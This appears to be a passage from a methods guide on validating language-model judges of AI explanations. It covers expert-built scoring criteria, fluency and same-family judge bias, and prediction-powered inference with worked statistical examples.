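Experts can also decide what a good explanation contains and have the model check for it. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with ten experts in medicine, astronomy and psychology, for seven tasks such as predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI research tool drafted criteria from the literature, and the experts removed, added and revised them until they agreed. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 increases the risk.

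GPT-5-mini then scores each written explanation in three steps:

1. It splits the explanation into single claims.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help explain the prediction, and groups the rest by criterion.
3. It labels each group as a complete, partial or absent match with its criterion, worth 1, 0.5 or 0 points.

Each claim receives the best score of any group it belongs to, and discarded claims receive 0. The explanation's score is the average over all its claims. If an explanation makes four claims that score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, it gets 0.375.

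An early version of the procedure scored claims one at a time. The experts improved it by pointing out that some criteria need several facts together. For example, one set of warning signs for sepsis requires at least two abnormal findings. The team also dropped a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 because the scores changed from run to run. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes a similar result from another team, whose ten-point scale separated only three real levels of quality. A judge with three clear categories is therefore likely to be more useful than one with ten.

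The validation is less thorough than the design. The experts trained machine-learning PhD students and the authors, who then checked 35 explanations. By their ratings, the final scoring step had an accuracy of 0.92, but they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.41). The experts themselves reviewed 10 to 20 claims per task. Havaldar and colleagues say the experts largely agreed with the judge but don't report how often.

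Model judges seem to do best when a criterion describes something directly visible in the text, and worse when applying it takes professional judgement. In psychology, the judge reliably recognised explicit politeness such as "thank you" but gave full credit to a "we" that referred to an institution rather than a shared identity. In surgery, the experts, unlike the judge, noticed claims about tissue that was not in the image. In astronomy, the judge accepted fading light as full evidence for one type of supernova, although many other short-lived events fade in the same way.

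This approach suits medical coding quite well, because coders could write down what counts as evidence for each diagnosis. The resulting scores would still measure plausibility. In the T-FIX tasks, explanations with higher scores mostly did not come with more accurate predictions.

### Fluent explanations and related models

*RPRA* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer certain lengths and styles. This bias is a particular danger with explanations, because a judge may prefer a fluent but wrong written rationale to a correct set of highlights that looks fragmentary. In Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues' study, adding a plot to an explanation raised GPT-5.4's ratings on all eight qualities, including faithfulness, even though a plot does not change what the method computed.

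A researcher can test for this bias with the placebo explanations described earlier. If the judge rates a fluent explanation taken from another case as highly as the real one, its ratings of real explanations mean little. The judge also needs the same blinding as the experts, and showing it each pair in both orders takes almost no extra effort.

The judge should come from a different model family than the model that wrote the explanations. Models from one family share much of their training, so a judge may approve of the same phrases and overlook the same mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges that it could not separate the general faults of model judges from faults specific to one family, because all its agents and judges came from the same family. Havaldar and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score explanations from several models, including GPT-5-mini itself. They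 repeated part of the scoring with two judges from other families and found similar rankings, which is reassuring but does not replace a comparison with experts. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so using another family reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Combining many model ratings with a few expert ones

A biased judge can still be useful if experts measure its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this for any model's predictions. The estimate is the model's average rating of all items, plus the average difference between the experts and the model on the items that experts rated:

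$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j-f_j).$$

Here $f$ is the model's rating, $Y$ is the expert's rating, $N$ is the number of items the model rated, and $n$ is the number the experts rated.

Suppose a model judge rates 1,000 explanations at an average of 3.9 out of 5. Experts rate a random 50 of these at an average of 3.2, while the model's average for the same 50 is 3.8. The model therefore overrates the sample by 0.6 points on average, and the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is $3.9-0.6=3.3$. This is slightly higher than the experts' average because the model's lower average for the 50 suggests that they were a little worse than the rest.

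If both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of one point and their correlation is 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 3.08 to 3.52. With the 50 expert ratings alone, it runs from 2.92 to 3.48. The 1,000 model ratings alone give a much narrower interval, from 3.84 to 3.96, which excludes both other estimates.

This correction adds noise if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the model's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

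$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda(\bar f_N-\bar f_n).$$

The bars denote averages over the 50 or the 1,000 items. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the model. In this example the best weight equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 gives an estimate of $3.2+0.7\times0.1=3.27$. The table shows how much the judge helps at different correlations. With the 50 expert ratings alone, the standard error is 0.141.

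| Correlation between model and expert ratings | Standard error, weight of 1 | Standard error, best weight | Expert ratings needed for the same precision without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 0.141 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.166 | 0.135 | 55 |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.123 | 66 |
| 0.7 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 94 |
| 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.068 | 217 |

A language model judge whose ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.3 saves about five expert ratings. Collecting more model ratings doesn't help much, because even at a correlation of 0.7, an unlimited number would be worth only 98 expert ratings.

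The researcher also has to estimate the best weight from the same 50 items. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that in small samples the weighted method beats the expert ratings alone only if the correlation is high enough, and is always worse if the correlation is zero. If the observed correlation is 0.5, the 95% interval for the true correlation is 0.26 to 0.68, so the judge could be adding the equivalent of anywhere from 3 to 40 expert ratings.

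A comparison of methods depends on how well the model's preference for A over B correlates with the expert's preference on the same record. This correlation can be much lower than the one between their ratings, since the model and the expert may both give higher ratings when a record is clear. The researcher should apply the formula to the differences between the ratings of A and B, or correct each method's ratings separately. Suppose the model overrates method A by 1 point because its explanations are fluent, and method B by 0.2. Subtracting the average bias of 0.6 from both would leave A's false lead of 0.8 points unchanged.

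The standard formula requires the experts to rate a random sample of the items. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions for evaluating AI share a similar assumption, although some newer ones let earlier results influence which items people rate. A researcher who sends experts only the cases where the judge seemed unsure needs one of these newer versions. The judge's instructions must also be final before the comparison. If the researcher adjusts them until the judge agrees with the 50 expert ratings, the judge will seem more accurate than it is on the other 950 items.

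### More items, but no more experts

Model ratings can make up for having few documents, but not for having few experts. The earlier planning example, in which three experts rated two methods on 24 documents, shows the difference.

Suppose a model judge also rates both methods on 480 documents, including those 24, and its preferences have a correlation of 0.7 with the panel's average preferences. With the best weight, the standard error for a claim about the three experts falls from 0.18 to 0.13 points. For experts in general it falls only from 0.32 to 0.29, because the judge's ratings only help estimate what these three experts would have said about more documents. If one of them has unusual tastes, the corrected ratings will reproduce those tastes across all 480 documents.

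Software for prediction-powered inference usually treats each expert rating as independent. With three experts, its confidence interval therefore applies only to those three, and it may be too narrow even for them if each document has several highlights. Asking a model to play 20 different clinicians doesn't help, because the variation between those roles comes from the model and may not resemble the variation between real clinicians.

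### When a model judge is defensible

The expert check a judge needs depends on what would go wrong if its ratings were misleading.

| Use | When it is defensible | Expert check |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing experts | For narrow questions with a clear answer, such as whether a highlight mentions the diagnosis | Experts answer the same question for a random sample from every method, and the researcher reports agreement for each method |
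| Screening methods | When the judge removes only methods it rates far below the others | Experts also rate a few explanations from the rejected methods |
| Adding ratings | When the experts' items are a random sample and the correction is separate for each method | The expert ratings in the formula, with the experts-only result reported beside the combined one |

A model judge can't replace experts in a study of utility, because its decisions don't show whether a clinician would catch more errors with an explanation. Using the judge to screen methods is less risky, since experts still make the final comparison, but they won't see a good method that the judge screens out. Feng and colleagues' judges mostly found the best system but disagreed about the others, so a shortlist of three or four methods is safer than one of two. A simple baseline should stay on the shortlist whatever its score.

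As with functional scores, the experts should lock their own ratings before seeing the judge's. *ExCritique* cites a study in which showing people automatic quality scores influenced whether they thought a model's predictions were correct. The researcher should also record the exact model version and instructions, and repeat the expert check after changing either. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that single scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes, so a bias measured for one version may not apply to the next.
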